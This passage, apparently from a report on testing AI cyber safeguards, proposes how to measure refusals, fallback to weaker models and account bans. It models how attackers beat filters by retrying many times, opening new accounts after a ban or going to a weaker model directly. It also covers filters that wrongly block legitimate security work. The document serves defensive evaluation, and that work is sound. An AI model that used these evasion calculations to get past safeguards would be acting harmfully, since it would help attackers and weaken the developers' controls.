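| Refused | The model declines or a filter withholds the answer | Which of the two happened, where this is visible |
| Halted | An agent stops partway through the task | What it had already produced |
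| Account restricted | Later requests fail or meet stricter limits | How many flags came first, and how long the restriction lasts |

A request can have more than one outcome, because a refusal may also trigger a restriction. "Answered" covers everything from a working exploit to vague advice, so experts who don't know which product an answer came from should judge whether it would help.

Some tasks should run over several turns. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a 13 November paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A tester might ask first for a code review, then for a file that crashes the program, and finally for an exploit. The turn at which the product stops helping is more informative than its answer to the last request alone.

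Running forty tasks ten times each through three kinds of account on two channels would take 2,400 runs per developer. Ten runs are still too few to measure the block rate for a single task precisely. If a filter blocks none of the ten, its true block rate for that task could be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers should therefore compare groups of tasks.

Developers should publish, for each kind of account, how often users got useful help with harmful tasks and how often they succeeded at legitimate ones. Combining the two rates into a single score would require deciding how many blocked defenders are worth one stopped attacker, and a hospital and a software company may reasonably disagree about that.

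This test would measure how the products respond to plain requests. Measuring how well they resist deliberate attack would require the red-team comparison described earlier.

### What could distort the results

Developers change their classifiers without notice, so a product tested in March might look better than one tested in January only because its classifiers are newer. Testers should alternate between products over the same few weeks and repeat some early tasks at the end. If the results for those tasks differ, the safeguards have probably changed.

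Terms of service are harder to deal with, because a tester who sends harmful requests without permission may lose the account before the test is finished, as happened in the *Feyospace-v1* study. But a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently. One solution is for the developer's leadership to approve the test while an independent body keeps the list of accounts secret from the staff who run the safeguards.

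If a developer hides a fallback to a weaker model, testers may mistake that model's answers for the top model's. They can check for a hidden switch by adding harmless tasks that the top model usually solves and the weaker model usually fails. A sudden drop in performance on those tasks after a suspicious request would suggest a switch but not prove it, because a model's results also vary from run to run.

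The tests also affect the accounts. An account that sends twenty ransomware requests may get stricter treatment on its next harmless question. Testers therefore need several accounts of each kind, and should send the tasks in random order and use some accounts only for legitimate work. They must also keep replacing the new accounts, which do not stay new for long.

Test results also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's coding tool retried some blocked requests automatically, while developers who use Claude through the API have to set up fallback themselves. Testers should run each product with its default settings and again with the settings its developer recommends. They also need to separate refusals from server faults and from tasks the model tried but could not complete. Running the same tasks with the cyber safeguards off, if the developer agrees, would show how much of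 the failure is due to lack of ability.

### How much does fallback help an attacker?

Some developers and researchers use test results to estimate how much risk remains. The Forum's report on mitigations describes how they compare the protected system with an unprotected one and vary the assumptions to see which affect the estimate most. A very small risk model of this kind shows why a test must record fallback and refusal separately.

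Suppose a safeguard blocks a harmful request with probability *b* and passes blocked requests to a weaker model. The attacker's expected success is:

*b* × (fallback model's success) + (1 − *b*) × (top model's success)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguard blocks 95% of requests and sends them to a fallback model that completes 30% of the tasks, while the top model completes 60%. The attacker's expected success rate is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.315. If the developer refused blocked requests outright, the rate would be 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03.

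Better filtering barely helps in the fallback case. Blocking 99% of requests instead of 95% reduces the attacker's success only from 0.315 to 0.303. With blocking still at 95%, a fallback model that completed 10% of the tasks instead of 30% would reduce it to 0.125. A developer that uses fallback should therefore give the weaker model's safeguards at least as much attention as its classifier's block rate.

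The tenfold gap between fallback and refusal disappears if attackers can get the weaker model anyway. An attacker refused by Fable could use Opus 4.8 directly, or download an open model of similar ability, and still succeed 30% of the time, which would make their total 0.315 again.

Fallback also helps honest users. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate requests and the models succeed at the same rates as before. Fallback then raises the share of legitimate tasks completed from 54% to 57%. If there are 1,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one, fallback adds 30 legitimate successes for every 0.285 harmful successes it adds. This is an excellent trade if the harmful task is defacing a website, but a bad one if it is shutting down a power grid.

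The formula makes several assumptions that may be wrong. The fallback model may have filters of its own, so it may complete far fewer of the blocked tasks than of tasks in general. A classifier may also catch difficult, obviously dangerous requests more often than easy ones, in which case the requests that get through do less harm than the formula suggests. But an attacker may keep a partial answer that the top model wrote before the block, or try again, which would make the harm greater than the formula suggests.

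### How much does a ban help?

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 39%, of getting at least one request through. If the developer bans the account at the third blocked request, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. These numbers are also invented.

On these assumptions, the ban is more effective than a much better filter would be. Without a ban, the developer would need to block about 99.94% of requests to get the same 3% over 50 attempts.

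But a banned attacker may open another account. With 17 accounts and three attempts on each, the chance of success is back to 40%. The ban then mainly adds to the effort an attack takes, and how much it adds depends on how hard the developer's identity checks make it to open a new account.

Real attempts are not independent either. If a filter detects the idea behind a prompt, 50 rewordings may all fail, and the attacker's true chance of success is well below 39%. An attacker who learns from each block may have a better chance than that. One success may also gain the attacker very little, because a single answer is rarely a complete attack and a later review of the logs may still lead to a ban.

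A strict ban can also seriously harm honest users. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of a security researcher's requests, and those flags are independent, the researcher has about a one in three chance of reaching three flags within 100 requests. A developer could reduce this risk by having a person review the account before the ban, or by counting only flags for the most dangerous requests. A direct test should therefore include long sessions of legitimate work as well as harmful requests, and record how often each leads to a restriction.
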